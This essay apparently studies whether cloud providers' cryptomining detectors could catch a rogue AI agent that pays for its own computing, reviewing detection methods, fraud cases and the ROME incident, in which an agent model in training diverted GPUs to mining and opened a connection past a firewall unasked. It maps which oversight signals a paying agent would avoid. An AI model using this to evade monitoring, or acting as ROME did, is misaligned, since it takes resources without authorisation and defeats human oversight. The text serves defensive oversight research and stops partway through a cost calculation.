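# Why methods for detecting cryptocurrency mining may miss AI agents that pay for their own cloud computing

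## The mining precedent and the argument against it

Cloud providers are companies that rent out computers over the internet. Some people use those computers to earn cryptocurrency without the permission of the account holder or the provider, which is called unauthorized mining. Providers and security firms have developed ways to detect it. The mining precedent is the argument that providers could therefore detect a rogue AI agent's use of computing in the same way. This would be useful, because a provider that can find an agent on its machines can also switch those machines off. Whether the argument holds depends on what mining detectors respond to, and on how much of that an agent would still produce if it paid its own bills.

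To mine Bitcoin and similar currencies, a computer applies a fixed mathematical function to one trial input after another until a result meets a set condition. Whoever finds such an input receives newly issued coins. A machine's expected earnings grow with the number of inputs it tries per second, so miners have a strong incentive to keep their machines busy around the clock. A single machine might take years to succeed, so most miners join a mining pool, a service that distributes work to many machines and splits the reward among the miners.

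Inference means running an AI model, after it has been trained on data, to produce outputs such as the next words of a reply. Inference and much cryptocurrency mining run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations in parallel. *Crossing the Rubika*, by the security company HiddenLayer, notes this overlap and reports that people have tried to exploit AI hosting providers to run miners.

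### What a cloud provider sees

A customer opens an account, adds a payment method and picks a machine from a menu. The machine is usually virtual. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that software divides a physical server into several virtual ones, each with its own operating system and with its code and data isolated from the rest. A customer can also rent a whole physical server and control all the software on it, but the provider still controls the network. Management software assigns the hardware, tracks which customer is using what, and produces the bill.

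All this leaves the provider with a good deal of information before it does any investigating.

| Kind of information | Examples | Does the provider have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | Name, billing address, card or bank data, internet addresses and times of access | Yes, routinely |
| Machines ordered | Type and number of processors, hours of use | Yes, for billing |
| Network connections | Outside addresses contacted, volume of traffic, traffic between servers | Available, because the provider runs the network; encryption usually hides the contents |
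| Telemetry | Power draw, processor load, memory use | Power draw commonly; detailed processor readings at some providers |
| Content | The customer's code, data and models | Normally no, by design |

Most of the table follows Heim and colleagues, who drew on providers' privacy policies and on six interviews with providers between October 2023 and February 2024. Providers' practices may have changed since then. Customers can hardly falsify the records of machines ordered or hours used, so Heim and colleagues consider these more trustworthy than account information, much of which a customer can fake to avoid identification.

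Much of the mining precedent relies on telemetry, which means measurements of a machine's activity that do not reveal the data being processed. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that NVIDIA's GPUs supply without slowing down the customer's work: processor and memory utilization, the amount of memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the rates at which data enter and leave the chip. Each was sampled once a second. A provider with such readings can tell that a GPU is being heavily used without knowing what it is computing. Workload classification means using telemetry or billing data to infer what kind of computation a customer is running.

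Much of the writing on this subject focuses on very large customers. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to recognize the training of the most advanced models, which in 2024 meant orders for tens of thousands of AI chips. They proposed ignoring the vast majority of other workloads. A single agent would be a far smaller customer.

### Rogue agents and the two ways they could run

An AI agent is a system in which a model plans a task, acts through software tools and uses the results to decide what to do next. A rogue agent acts outside the control of any person or organization responsible for it. A self-funded agent is a rogue agent that pays for its computing with money it holds or earns.

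Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, used published research and 14 expert interviews to examine how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control. One of their two scenarios is an agent that escapes its original environment and acquires resources by itself. They judged in June 2026 that existing systems had not fully demonstrated the abilities this would take, but that the gap was narrowing rapidly. They estimated that a highly active agent's model use would cost around $75 a day, but warned against assuming that an agent would pay at all, since it might instead break into other people's machines. Such an agent would resemble an unauthorized miner in at least that respect, so the mining precedent is harder to apply to an agent that pays for its own computing.

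Where the agent's model runs makes a large difference to what the cloud provider can observe.

A self-hosted agent runs its model on rented machines, usually with GPUs. The provider sees a GPU order, a bill that grows by the hour, and telemetry from the running model. The order need not be very large. A cybersecurity director whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed put the minimum for a system of frontier capability at eight to sixteen GPUs, rising to 72 or more for one common model design. Smaller models need fewer. The same study also describes a "fully local" agent that leaves almost no trace for an outside observer, but that agent runs on hardware its operator controls. When an agent runs on rented GPUs, a provider bills for them and can observe the hardware.

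An API-backed agent runs only its own program on a rented machine. It sends each reasoning step to a model company's paid service through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program makes requests of another. The heavy computation happens on the model company's hardware, so the rented machine can be small and cheap. The cloud provider sees a lightly loaded machine that connects repeatedly to the model company, while the model company sees the requests, the account that made them and the charges. Neither company has all of this information unless they share records or are the same firm.

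Legitimate users work this way all the time. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, described how one of its researchers ran agents in March 2026 on a personal machine rented from Amazon's EC2 service. The machine held an API key (the secret string that identifies a paying account) for publicly available models. These agents were not rogue, but a rogue agent set up the same way would also have a rented machine, a program and a key.

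### The mining precedent in its strongest form

The stronger version of the argument from mining is that the same kinds of records and classification techniques that expose miners could expose rogue agents, once engineers had adapted them. Nobody needs to defend the weaker version, in which providers run their existing mining detectors and wait for agents to turn up among the alerts.

Researchers have recognized cryptocurrency mining from the physical behavior of hardware, without reading anyone's files. Rahman and Tajdari, whose classifier separates AI training from all other GPU work, cite 2019 work by Gangwal and colleagues that used hardware measurements to discover covert mining, and they call this a "conceptually very similar problem" to theirs. If outside measurements can distinguish both mining and training from other work, they might also be able to pick out an agent.

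An agent can change its name or its stated business, but it also needs processors, electricity and a network connection, and on rented machines the provider supplies all three. Bollinger and colleagues similarly describe infrastructure traces as grounded in physical constraints that an agent cannot fully escape.

Miners have money at stake and reasons to avoid notice, but investigators still find them. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a study of applications on platforms that host AI models, identified 43 applications with embedded mining code, 42 on Hugging Face and one on Replicate. The mining precedent therefore includes platforms that also run AI workloads.

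Last, providers can act directly on what they detect on their own machines. Heim and Egan observe in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* that providers can monitor how much computing each customer uses through standard billing, and can restrict or cut off access at any stage. A provider that identified a rogue agent's account would only need to close it, without seizing any hardware.

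### The argument against it

The objection accepts that providers catch miners. It denies that the success carries over, because the things that give a miner away may be missing in an agent that pays. It has three steps:

1. Mining detection relies on four features of unauthorized mining: the computing is stolen or unpaid, the machine connects to a mining pool, it runs one computation at full load, and that computation is itself forbidden.
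2. A self-funded agent running ordinary inference need have none of these features.
3. Detectors built on those features would therefore miss it.

People describe and fight mining in ways that reflect each of the four features in step 1. On payment, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a miner that runs on a cloud AI platform until the user's free trial expires, and warns that attackers will abuse free trials or take over paying customers' accounts. In either case, somebody bears a cost they didn't agree to and has a reason to complain. The same miner connected to a mining pool that the attacker controlled. Security software can look for specific signs of such connections. Datadog says in *Detect and Stop Unauthorized Cryptomining in Your Cloud Workloads* that its product flags programs that look up internet names associated with mining or that start with typical mining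 instructions.

The third feature is behavior. A machine that repeats one calculation without pause should behave differently from a machine that serves a website or a database. *CryptoGuard* (2025), a detection system for cloud machines, is based on the similar hypothesis that machines with hidden miners make a different mix of system calls (requests from programs to the operating system) than machines without them.

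The fourth feature, which may matter more than the other three, is that identifying a program as mining comes close to establishing an offense. The provider must also establish that nobody gave permission, but it doesn't need to know who the miner is or what the coins are for. Datadog can therefore offer a rule that kills a mining program as soon as the software detects it.

Step 2 is the claim that a self-funded agent could lack all four features. It pays for its computing, so there is no unpaid bill and no defrauded account holder to complain. It doesn't need a mining pool; an API-backed agent connects to a model company, as the METR researcher's agents did, and a self-hosted agent need not connect to any outside model service. Its load may rise and fall with its tasks, and if the model runs elsewhere, there may be little load to see. Inference is also a service that providers advertise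 and sell, so a provider that classified the workload perfectly would learn only that the customer was running a language model, as many customers do. An agent that stole its computing or mined cryptocurrency to fund itself would still have some of the four features.

Step 3 follows only for detectors built on those four features, and other signals may exist. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents a program that looks for unsanctioned AI agents on an organization's own Windows computers. It combines several signals about the identity of the software and of the remote service it uses, each ambiguous by itself, from sources such as the list of running programs and the record of network connections. These signals do not depend on theft, pools or full load. However, reading them requires a view from inside the machine, which a cloud provider does not ordinarily have, so the program cannot simply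 replace a provider's detector. Providers might also find signals in their account records and identity checks, which the argument does not address.

Evidence could weaken any of the argument's three steps. Step 1 would be weaker if providers were found to catch miners who pay in full, contact no known pool or run at partial load, because detection would then rest on something other than the features listed. The most damaging finding for step 2 would be that agents cannot in practice open and keep an account without stolen cards or false papers, because that fraud would bring back a version of the first feature. Evidence that agents' inference differs from other customers' inference in its pattern of load or traffic would not restore any of the four features, but it would weaken the claim that agents' inference is ordinary. Step 3 can be tested most directly. Researchers could run test agents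 on properly paid accounts, apply detectors developed for mining, and count how many agents and how many innocent customers the detectors flagged.

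## How cloud providers detect unauthorized mining

Cloud providers look for signs of mining in the memory, network connections and processor behavior of a customer's machine, and in the activity of the account that ordered it. Most of the detectors that Google, Amazon and Microsoft describe are security services that protect a customer's account against intruders. They alert the customer, who decides what to do. Alerting the customer makes sense for unauthorized mining because the account holder is usually the victim and wants to know.

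### Scanning memory from outside the machine

The most direct technique is to examine the mining program itself. Google Cloud does this with VM Threat Detection, which is part of its hypervisor (the software that creates and runs virtual machines). It reads a virtual machine's memory while the machine runs, first when the customer creates the machine and then every 30 minutes. Because the scanner runs outside the machine, the customer doesn't have to install anything, and malware inside the machine has little opportunity to interfere.

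The scanner applies two tests. The first compares hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data. If the hashes of a program's memory match those of a known mining program, it is almost certainly the same program. This test works when miners reuse published software. The second test searches for patterns typical of mining programs, such as proof-of-work constants. These are fixed numbers required by the trial-and-error calculation that miners perform to earn coins. This test can recognize a program that Google has never seen before, because the currency's network would reject the results if a miner freely changed the calculation.

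Google Cloud's *Execution: Cryptocurrency Mining YARA Rule* advises the customer to check a pattern match by contacting the machine's owner, looking for unfamiliar programs with high processor use, and searching stored files for the names of common mining programs.

This technique does inspect the customer's data, so it is an exception to the claim that providers can recognize mining without looking inside the machine. Google Cloud says that automated systems do the processing and that the service analyzes only what it needs to detect threats. The scans also depend on the customer's subscription. Google enables them automatically for organizations on the Premium tier of Security Command Center, its security product, but those organizations can turn them off. Someone who rents a machine to break the rules has no reason to subscribe. Mining detection also focuses on Linux, and the service cannot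 scan machines with Arm processors or "Confidential" machines, which encrypt their memory.

Google could presumably fingerprint programs that run language models in the same way, but a match would not by itself indicate a violation.

### Connections to mining pools

A machine that mines in a pool has to keep contacting the pool to receive work and send back results. The cloud provider can see the pool's address even when this traffic is encrypted.

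Amazon Web Services (AWS) looks for such contacts with GuardDuty, its threat detection service. GuardDuty reads flow logs, which list the addresses a machine exchanges traffic with, and logs of the domain names the machine looks up. AWS's *GuardDuty EC2 finding types* describes separate alerts for when a machine contacts an address associated with cryptocurrency, looks up a domain name associated with cryptocurrency, or looks up a cryptocurrency-related domain with a poor reputation score. All three have high severity by default. AWS added the first in November 2018, according to its *Amazon GuardDuty Adds Three New Threat Detections* (2018).

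Google and Microsoft both use network connections to detect mining. Google's detectors check connections and domain name lookups against lists of IP addresses and domains known to be used for mining. Microsoft published the ten mining domains it saw most often in recent attacks on customers of Azure, its cloud service. It considers a connection from a customer's machine to any mining pool a strong sign that an intruder has taken over the account.

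A detector that relies on a list of mining pools will miss any pool that isn't on the list. The miner that the Cloud Security Alliance described used a pool that the attacker controlled, which would not be listed until somebody reported it. A firewall can sometimes detect mining through an unlisted pool from the format of the traffic, since a miner and its pool have to exchange messages in a format that both understand.

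The GuardDuty alerts also cover activity other than mining. AWS notes that they may be expected on a machine that manages cryptocurrency or takes part in other blockchain activity. An agent that kept its money in cryptocurrency might therefore trigger an alert without mining, but so would many legitimate businesses.

GuardDuty has an optional component that runs inside the operating system and can report that a mining program has started. This gives AWS more detail, but the evidence is less trustworthy. AWS's *GuardDuty Runtime Monitoring finding types* warns that an attacker may control some fields in the logs, such as file paths. Google's memory scanner avoids much of this problem by running outside the machine it scans.

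### Processor load and hardware counters

Mining keeps a processor busy, but so do video encoding, scientific simulation and many games, so a detector that looked only at processor load would raise many false alarms. It would also miss miners that pause while the owner is using the machine. Researchers have had better results with hardware performance counters, which are registers in a processor that count events such as completed instructions, wrongly predicted branches, and failed attempts to find data in the processor's fast memory. Mining repeats one algorithm, so it keeps producing these events in similar proportions.

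In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) tested this idea on two laptops with different Intel processors. They ran miners for 11 cryptocurrencies, chosen to cover the algorithms used by the ten largest pools. For comparison, they ran 11 other tasks, including video encoding, a molecular simulation, a Skype call, a Netflix film and a computer game. They recorded 50 samples of each program on each laptop, each lasting 30 seconds. In each sample, they counted 28 types of event ten times a second, giving 8,400 readings. They reduced these to 336 summary statistics, such as means and variances, and trained a classifier to separate mining from everything else.

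The better of their two classifiers made no errors on the first laptop and was 99.9% accurate on the second. Five-second samples worked nearly as well. When the researchers trained the classifier on one Bitcoin mining program and tested it on another, accuracy stayed above 99%, which suggests that it had learned the underlying algorithm and not the quirks of a particular program. It also identified which currency a miner was working on with nearly 99% accuracy.

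These results are impressive, but the test was easier than the problem a cloud provider faces. Half of the samples were mining, whereas a provider would be looking for a small minority. The researchers recorded each program separately and restarted the laptop between samples, while a cloud server may run many customers' programs at once. The comparison tasks didn't include a web server, a database or a language model. A profile learned on one type of processor didn't work on another, so a provider would have to collect new samples for every type it rents out. Gangwal and colleagues regard this as manageable because manufacturers release only a limited number of processors.

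Other researchers had already applied the approach to cloud machines in 2017, using hardware counters to detect mining on both CPUs and GPUs. They accounted for the noise that virtualization adds to the readings, and reported a detection rate of about 99.7% with a performance overhead below 0.01%. Google now lists hardware counters among the information that VM Threat Detection analyzes, but does not say how much they contribute to the results.

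*Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) notes that miners can alter the measurements used to detect them by slowing themselves down or running other tasks at the same time. Gangwal and colleagues concede this but argue that such a miner tries fewer inputs per second and earns less. Their detector is therefore robust only against miners who want to maximize their earnings. It is reasonable to assume that miners want this, but much less reasonable to assume the same of an agent doing inference, whose success need not depend on keeping the processor fully busy.

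### What the account does before mining starts

Miners who break into a cloud account tend to reveal themselves before they start mining. They need a lot of computing quickly, because the owner may notice and shut them out at any moment. Microsoft says that in the attacks it had investigated by 2023, attackers usually started by obtaining a legitimate user's credentials. Nearly all the compromised accounts its incident responders saw lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The attackers then used up the account's quota, the limit on how much computing it may rent, or requested a higher one, which was risky because the provider reviews such requests. Some attackers raised quotas as much as a month before they deployed any machines.

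The orders often look unusual. In one case, the attacker deployed GPUs across several regions within three hours. The user accounts had never created machines before, nobody in that environment had used GPUs, and the regions were unusual for the customer. Another sign was a burst of failed orders from a user who requested many types of processor without having the quota. Microsoft's security products check for such patterns, including the mass creation of GPU machines and suspicious installation of GPU drivers.

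Google Cloud's *Cryptomining detection best practices* separates early signs from signs of mining itself. The early signs include a leaked account key on the code-sharing site GitHub, changes made through the anonymizing network Tor, and sudden activity by a dormant account. Memory matches and contacts with known mining addresses come later, when a miner is already running. The distinction matters for AI agents because none of the early signs is specific to mining, and a leaked key is just as suspicious if the thief intends to run a language model.

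A customer's orders mostly look unusual by comparison with that customer's own past. An order for sixteen GPUs is an anomaly for an accounting firm that has only ever rented web servers, but it may be normal for a new account whose owner says it is an AI company. Microsoft says that a provider may be able to detect abuse of its free trials, but that mining in a compromised account is harder to identify because the attacker is using a legitimate customer's access.

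### The campaign of November 2025

A mining campaign that AWS described in late 2025 shows how these signals work together. According to *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign*, the attacker had credentials with nearly full administrative powers over customers' accounts. The attacker first checked how many machines each account could rent and whether the credentials allowed launching new ones. Miners were running within ten minutes of the first access.

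In some attacks, the intruder created more than 50 clusters for running packaged programs. The intruder also set up 14 groups of virtual machines that could grow automatically, with a target of 20 machines and a maximum of 999. Some groups requested GPU and machine-learning hardware, and others requested ordinary processors. When these groups reached their limits, the intruder ordered more machines individually to use up the remaining quota. The mining script used every available processor core and connected to a public pool. The intruder also changed a setting that victims had to reverse before they could delete the machines, which slowed the response.

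GuardDuty's anomaly detection flagged the credentials because they were used from an unusual network and location, and for operations unusual in those accounts. Its lists of suspicious addresses included the pool's domains. For customers who had enabled monitoring inside their machines, it could also detect the mining program. A newer feature combined separate signals into one critical alert about a group of compromised machines. AWS first identified the campaign as a whole when its engineers found similar techniques in many customers' accounts, a comparison no single customer could have made.

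The case is good evidence that a provider can connect weak signals across its customers, but it shows less about how quickly or completely the provider detects mining. AWS is describing the success of its own product, and it doesn't report the number of victims, their losses, or the time between the start of mining and the first alert. It says the campaign began on November 2, and The Hacker News (2025), reporting on AWS's findings, dates the first detection to the same day. If both are right, AWS noticed something within a day, but that wouldn't show how long the typical victim's machines kept mining.

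If the intruder had run language models on these accounts instead of miners, the unusual location, unusual operations and sudden orders would have remained, but there would have been no mining program or contact with a mining pool. Much of what AWS detected was therefore evidence that the accounts had been taken over. Such evidence would help detect an agent that steals its computing, but would be of little use against one that opens its own account.

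### Rules against mining

Detecting mining is more useful when the provider forbids it, because the provider can then act without proving much else. Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program* states that running mining software on Google Cloud violates the company's terms of service. The terms make an exception for customers who have Google's prior written approval. A customer who mines without that approval violates the terms even on an account they pay for themselves.

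In its GuardDuty guidance, AWS tells customers who mine or manage cryptocurrency on a machine that the alerts may reflect expected activity, and recommends suppressing them for that machine. This advice isn't a contract, so it doesn't settle what AWS permits. But it implies that a GuardDuty alert doesn't show whether the account holder authorized the activity.

The argument against the mining precedent rests partly on the mining computation itself being forbidden. Google Cloud does forbid mining without its written approval, and Google should know which customers it has approved. But if a provider lets account holders decide whether to allow mining, it is a violation only when the account holder hasn't permitted it, and the provider has to ask them to find out. Mining would then be somewhat closer to inference than the argument suggests, though still very different, because providers actively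 sell inference and few customers have a reason to mine.

### An AI agent that mined: the ROME case

Mining detection has caught an AI agent in at least one reported case. *Let It Flow* (Weixun Wang et al., 2025) describes how a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained an agent model called ROME. Part of the training used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores. ROME could call software tools and run code inside sandboxes, environments meant to isolate a program from other systems.

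Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from a research team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic patterns consistent with mining. The researchers at first suspected an ordinary cause, such as a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred over several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing.

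The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its own training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was calling tools and executing code, and the team found in the model's logs that it had initiated the actions that caused the traffic. Wang and colleagues report that the agent had diverted GPUs from training to cryptocurrency mining. In another instance, it had opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address that could allow remote access past the firewall. Neither action was requested in any task or needed to complete one.

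In this case, a conventional firewall that nobody had designed to find rogue AI raised the first alarm. The researchers say their training measurements had not alerted them. If an escaped agent mined cryptocurrency on a cloud provider's machines to earn money, the same kind of firewall could well detect it.

The firewall detected suspicious traffic, but it did not show that an AI was responsible. The researchers' first two guesses were wrong, and they found the answer in the model's logs and the records of its training episodes. A cloud provider would not ordinarily have such records for a customer's agent. Without them, it can still shut down a miner, but it may struggle to detect an agent that does nothing suspicious.

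ROME also had most of the features that make miners detectable. It was using someone else's computing without paying, for a purpose the owner had not approved, and its traffic resembled mining traffic. The case therefore can't show whether a provider would notice a self-funded agent that only ran inference.

Wang and colleagues describe the incident in a few paragraphs of a long technical report. They do not name the currency or say how long the mining lasted, how much computing was diverted, or how much money, if any, it earned. They also do not explain how they confirmed the mining beyond the match between alerts and logs. The case is therefore a poor basis for conclusions about how often agents mine or how quickly firewalls catch them.

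### How much mining goes undetected

The share of miners that providers miss is unknown, and the commonly cited figures don't measure it. Google Cloud's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* recounts that 86% of the compromised cloud instances in one Google threat report had performed mining. Tim Peacock, a product manager at Google Cloud, later cited a September 2022 report in which 65% of compromised accounts had experienced mining. The first figure counts instances and the second counts accounts, so the difference is not necessarily a decline. More importantly, both figures cover only compromises that somebody had already discovered. They may overstate how common mining is among all compromises, because an intruder who runs up a large bill is easier to notice than one who quietly copies files.

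Laboratory results do not show how often cloud providers miss mining, because they measure how well a classifier recognizes miners that the researchers started themselves. Google's protection program provides some indirect evidence. Google offers eligible customers credits of up to $1 million in any 12-month period if it fails to notify them of a mining attack, and it would be unlikely to do so if it expected to miss expensive attacks frequently. However, the offer excludes several Google Cloud services and machine types, and a warning about leaked credentials counts as notification even if no detector recognizes the mining. The number of claims would therefore understate how often the mining detectors fail.

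A provider could measure its miss rate more directly by running its own mining programs on ordinary test accounts, varying the software and intensity, and counting how many its detectors missed. It would still learn little about how many real miners of each kind there are.

Miners who open and pay for their own cloud accounts are probably the least understood. There is no victim to complain, no stolen credentials to trace, and no previous customer's usage to compare with theirs. There may be very few of these miners, since Microsoft considers mining on paid cloud machines unprofitable. But they would be the closest human counterpart to a self-funded agent, and most recorded detections involve other kinds of miners.

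## What changes when the agent pays

Few people mine cryptocurrency on cloud machines they pay for, because the coins are worth much less than the rent. Most cloud mining therefore uses stolen or unpaid computing, which leads to complaints and debts that a provider can notice without knowing what the machine was computing. A self-funded agent that paid its bills would cause neither, so the provider would lose those signals and some of its reason to look for others. Some mining detectors would still work. Google's memory scanner, for example, would detect a mining program on a paid machine as easily as on a stolen one.

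### Why miners rarely pay for cloud machines

Currencies such as Bitcoin and Monero release new coins on a set schedule. If mining becomes profitable, more people join and each miner's share shrinks. Competition tends to push earnings down toward the costs of the most efficient miners, who own suitable hardware and buy cheap electricity. A cloud customer pays for the provider's electricity, hardware, buildings, staff and profit. *A Floating Battleground*, a paper by Fuentes, Hilt and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro, describes even legitimate mining as a business with tiny margins.

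Ordinary cloud machines are also poorly suited to mining. Mining earns more on a GPU, but most cloud machines don't have one. Intruders usually mine Monero, whose algorithm runs comparatively well on ordinary processors. Fuentes and colleagues consider mining on these machines worthwhile only because somebody else pays for the electricity, and only if the intruder controls many of them.

Lang (2022), in *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*, put figures on the loss. Lang worked for Sysdig, a cloud security company that was investigating TeamTNT, a group (or possibly one person) that broke into cloud machines to mine Monero. Sysdig's researchers traced about 40 coins to the group's wallets, worth about $8,100 in April 2022. They then ran a miner on various AWS machines and found that earning one coin took about $11,000 of rent, the median across the configurations they tried. The sums are simple:

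- Each coin was worth about $8,100 ÷ 40, or roughly $200.
- A paying customer would have lost about $11,000 − $200 = $10,800 on every coin.
- Each dollar of rent produced a little under two cents of Monero.

Renting a more powerful machine would not have helped, because the rent rose about as fast as the mining speed. Lang estimated that victims paid more than $430,000 in total, or $53 for each dollar TeamTNT earned.

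Sysdig sells protection against such attacks, and both cloud prices and coin prices have changed since 2022. But even if the researchers had overestimated the rent tenfold, a paying miner would still have lost more than 80 cents of every dollar spent on rent.

A thief doesn't care about this ratio, because any coins are profit. Fuentes and colleagues found that even a few hours on a stolen machine could pay off, and that rival groups fought over the same machines and removed one another's software. In the November 2025 campaign, the intruder set up groups that could grow to 999 machines each, which makes sense because someone who doesn't pay for machines has no reason to stop ordering them. An agent that pays has a reason to order only the machines it needs, because any others use up money it could spend on staying in operation. Payment should therefore make sudden, enormous orders less likely,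 as well as prevent complaints about the bill.

By the same arithmetic, a self-funded agent has little reason to mine on rented machines. ROME mined on GPUs that its developers were already paying for. An agent that rented machines at Sysdig's 2022 prices to mine Monero would have run out of money quickly, so a self-funded agent that tracked its costs would probably never trigger a mining detector this way.

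### What non-payment reveals

The most obvious sign is a bill the account holder doesn't recognize. Fuentes and colleagues ran a common mining program on one of their own cloud machines, which also hosted a web service. Processor use rose from an average of 13% to 100%, and the projected monthly cost rose from about $20 to $130. The web service became slow and at times unusable, so an owner who never looked at the bill might still have noticed the problem.

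The bill is a less dependable warning than this experiment suggests. The test machine's price depended on how hard its processor worked. If a machine has a fixed hourly price, a miner hidden on it may add almost nothing to the bill, although new machines ordered by an intruder always add to it. Somebody also has to be checking, and Fuentes and colleagues observe that companies leave cloud machines running after a project ends, when the department that created them has stopped monitoring them.

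If a miner signs up with a stolen card, the cardholder may ask the bank to reverse the payment. The provider then learns of the fraud from the bank, even if it hadn't noticed anything. If the miner just doesn't pay, the provider's billing system records the debt. In both cases the provider has supplied computing for nothing. It may also lose money on a hijacked account if it refunds the victim. These losses give it a reason to find out what happened.

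| Result of non-payment | What the provider learns | If an agent pays with its own money | If an agent pays with a stolen card |
|---|---|---|---|
| A victim sees the bill | The account holder complains of unknown charges | The agent's account has no victim | The cardholder may notice the charge |
| Disputed charges | A bank reverses a payment | Nobody has grounds to dispute it | Likely, though perhaps weeks later |
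| Unpaid balances | The billing system shows a debt | The agent settles the bill | A debt appears when the payment fails or is reversed |
| Loss to the provider | Its accounts show a write-off or refund | The provider earns revenue | The provider loses the reversed payments |

These signals tend to arrive after the computing is done, but they let a provider act on a debt or a reversed payment without classifying the workload. A month of stolen computing looks the same in the accounts whether it was used for video rendering or mining. Rogue inference would look the same too, if nobody had paid for it.

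If an agent ran out of money, it would leave an unpaid balance, and the provider would probably suspend the account, as it would for any customer who stopped paying. The suspension would stop the agent on those machines, but the provider might never learn that the customer had been an agent.

### The Parks case

Charles O. Parks III mined cryptocurrency on cloud accounts that he had opened himself, under the names of businesses that looked real, and then did not pay the bills. His case falls between mining on hijacked accounts, which makes up most recorded cases of cloud mining, and mining by a customer who pays in full.

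According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, Parks defrauded two cloud providers of more than $3.5 million worth of computing between January and August 2021. He used it to mine nearly $1 million worth of Ether, Litecoin and Monero. He registered many accounts under different names, company affiliations and emails. Some of the email addresses belonged to companies he operated, MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC.

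Parks also justified needing so much computing by telling one provider that he was building a global online training company and wanted to serve 10,000 students at once. Neither the company nor the students existed, but a new account has no past orders that would make its first ones look abnormal.

The providers gave Parks elevated levels of service. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Case* adds that he tricked them into deferring his bills, which would have delayed their noticing that he wasn't paying. When they eventually asked about questionable data usage and growing unpaid balances, he deflected their questions. According to prosecutors' allegations reported by The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, Parks allegedly set up five accounts at one provider, and twice began using a new one within a day of the provider suspending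 the last for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity." If so, the provider could recognize a bad account but had difficulty stopping the same person from using another.

Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz. Prosecutors had also charged him with money laundering and unlawful monetary transactions, but none of the charges was for mining itself.

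If Parks had paid for the computing, he would have lost more than $2.5 million. His coins were worth at most 29 cents for each dollar of computing, compared with TeamTNT's two cents. Coin prices were high in 2021, and Ether mining was well suited to GPUs. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, so Ether can no longer be mined.

An agent could pay for the same kind of account and still achieve its purpose, because it would be renting machines to run a model, and the value of the model's output does not depend on competition among miners. If the bills had been paid, the providers would have had no growing balances to ask about and would not have suspended accounts for non-payment. They might still have asked about data usage. The training company would still have been fake, but the providers would have had less reason to check.

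These Justice Department announcements do not explain how the providers first became suspicious, or whether they knew that Parks was mining before they suspended him. The questions about data usage may have come before the unpaid bills or because of them. The case is good evidence that a plausible business can obtain a great deal of computing over several months, but much weaker evidence about what would expose such a business if it paid.

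### Whether a provider would investigate a paying customer

A provider that cares only about its own money should investigate a customer when

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the customer is causing the provider a loss, L is the loss that an investigation would prevent, and C is the cost of investigating, including the risk of driving away an honest customer. An unpaid balance raises both p and L. In Parks's case, L ran into the millions. For a customer who pays on time, L may be close to zero or even negative, because closing the account would end a source of revenue.

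The amounts at stake can also be very small. An API-backed agent could run its program on a machine like the one Fuentes and colleagues rented for about $20 a month. That is $240 a year, and a few hours of an investigator's time could cost more. A self-hosted agent would spend much more on GPUs, so the provider would have more to lose if the agent stopped paying. But the provider would also want to keep a customer who reliably pays for several GPUs.

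Providers have some reasons to investigate even customers who pay. Google could investigate a paying miner to enforce its ban on unapproved mining. If a machine sends spam or attacks other computers, the victims may complain to the provider, and other networks may start blocking the provider's addresses. A provider may also worry that a payment will turn out to be stolen, or that a customer is subject to sanctions. A provider that investigated for any of these reasons might come across a rogue agent.

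However, an agent that paid with its own money and used its machines only to run a model might give the provider none of these reasons. If the agent caused harm elsewhere, for example by deceiving people through messages sent from other services, the victims might not know which cloud provider it used.

Much of the harm a rogue agent could cause would fall on people other than the provider, so the provider may have too little incentive to look for one. Bollinger and colleagues note that the companies able to see the relevant traces, such as cloud providers and sellers of model access, are not the ones currently monitoring for AI safety risks. They call for formal arrangements to share data with independent monitors. Legal duties or liability would instead make the harm to others part of the provider's own loss, which would raise L in the inequality above even for a customer with a perfect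 payment record.

### What an agent would have to spend

Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent would cost about $75 a day, which corresponds to 5 million output tokens at $15 per million. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and model companies usually charge separately for the tokens a model reads (input) and writes (output). Five million tokens a day is about 58 per second around the clock, so the estimate describes an agent that is almost always writing. An agent that spent most of its time waiting for programs to finish or people to reply would use fewer.

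Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed* lists the July 2026 price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model, as $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At that price, 5 million output tokens cost $150, twice the original estimate, excluding input tokens.

Input can easily cost more than output, because at each step an agent typically sends the model its instructions, a record of its earlier work and the latest results from its tools. If the model reads five tokens for each one it writes, the agent would need 25 million input tokens a day, which would cost $125 and bring the total to $275. If it reads twenty tokens for each one it writes, the input would cost $500 and the total would be $650. Both ratios are assumptions for illustration. Much of the input is the same at every step, so discounts for repeated input would lower these totals. The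 $75 estimate may still be reasonable for a less expensive model, but it is too low for GPT-5.6 Sol at this level of activity.

An agent doesn't have to earn this much immediately. If it has savings of S dollars, spends c dollars a day and earns r dollars a day, and if c is greater than r, its money will last

S ÷ (c − r) days.

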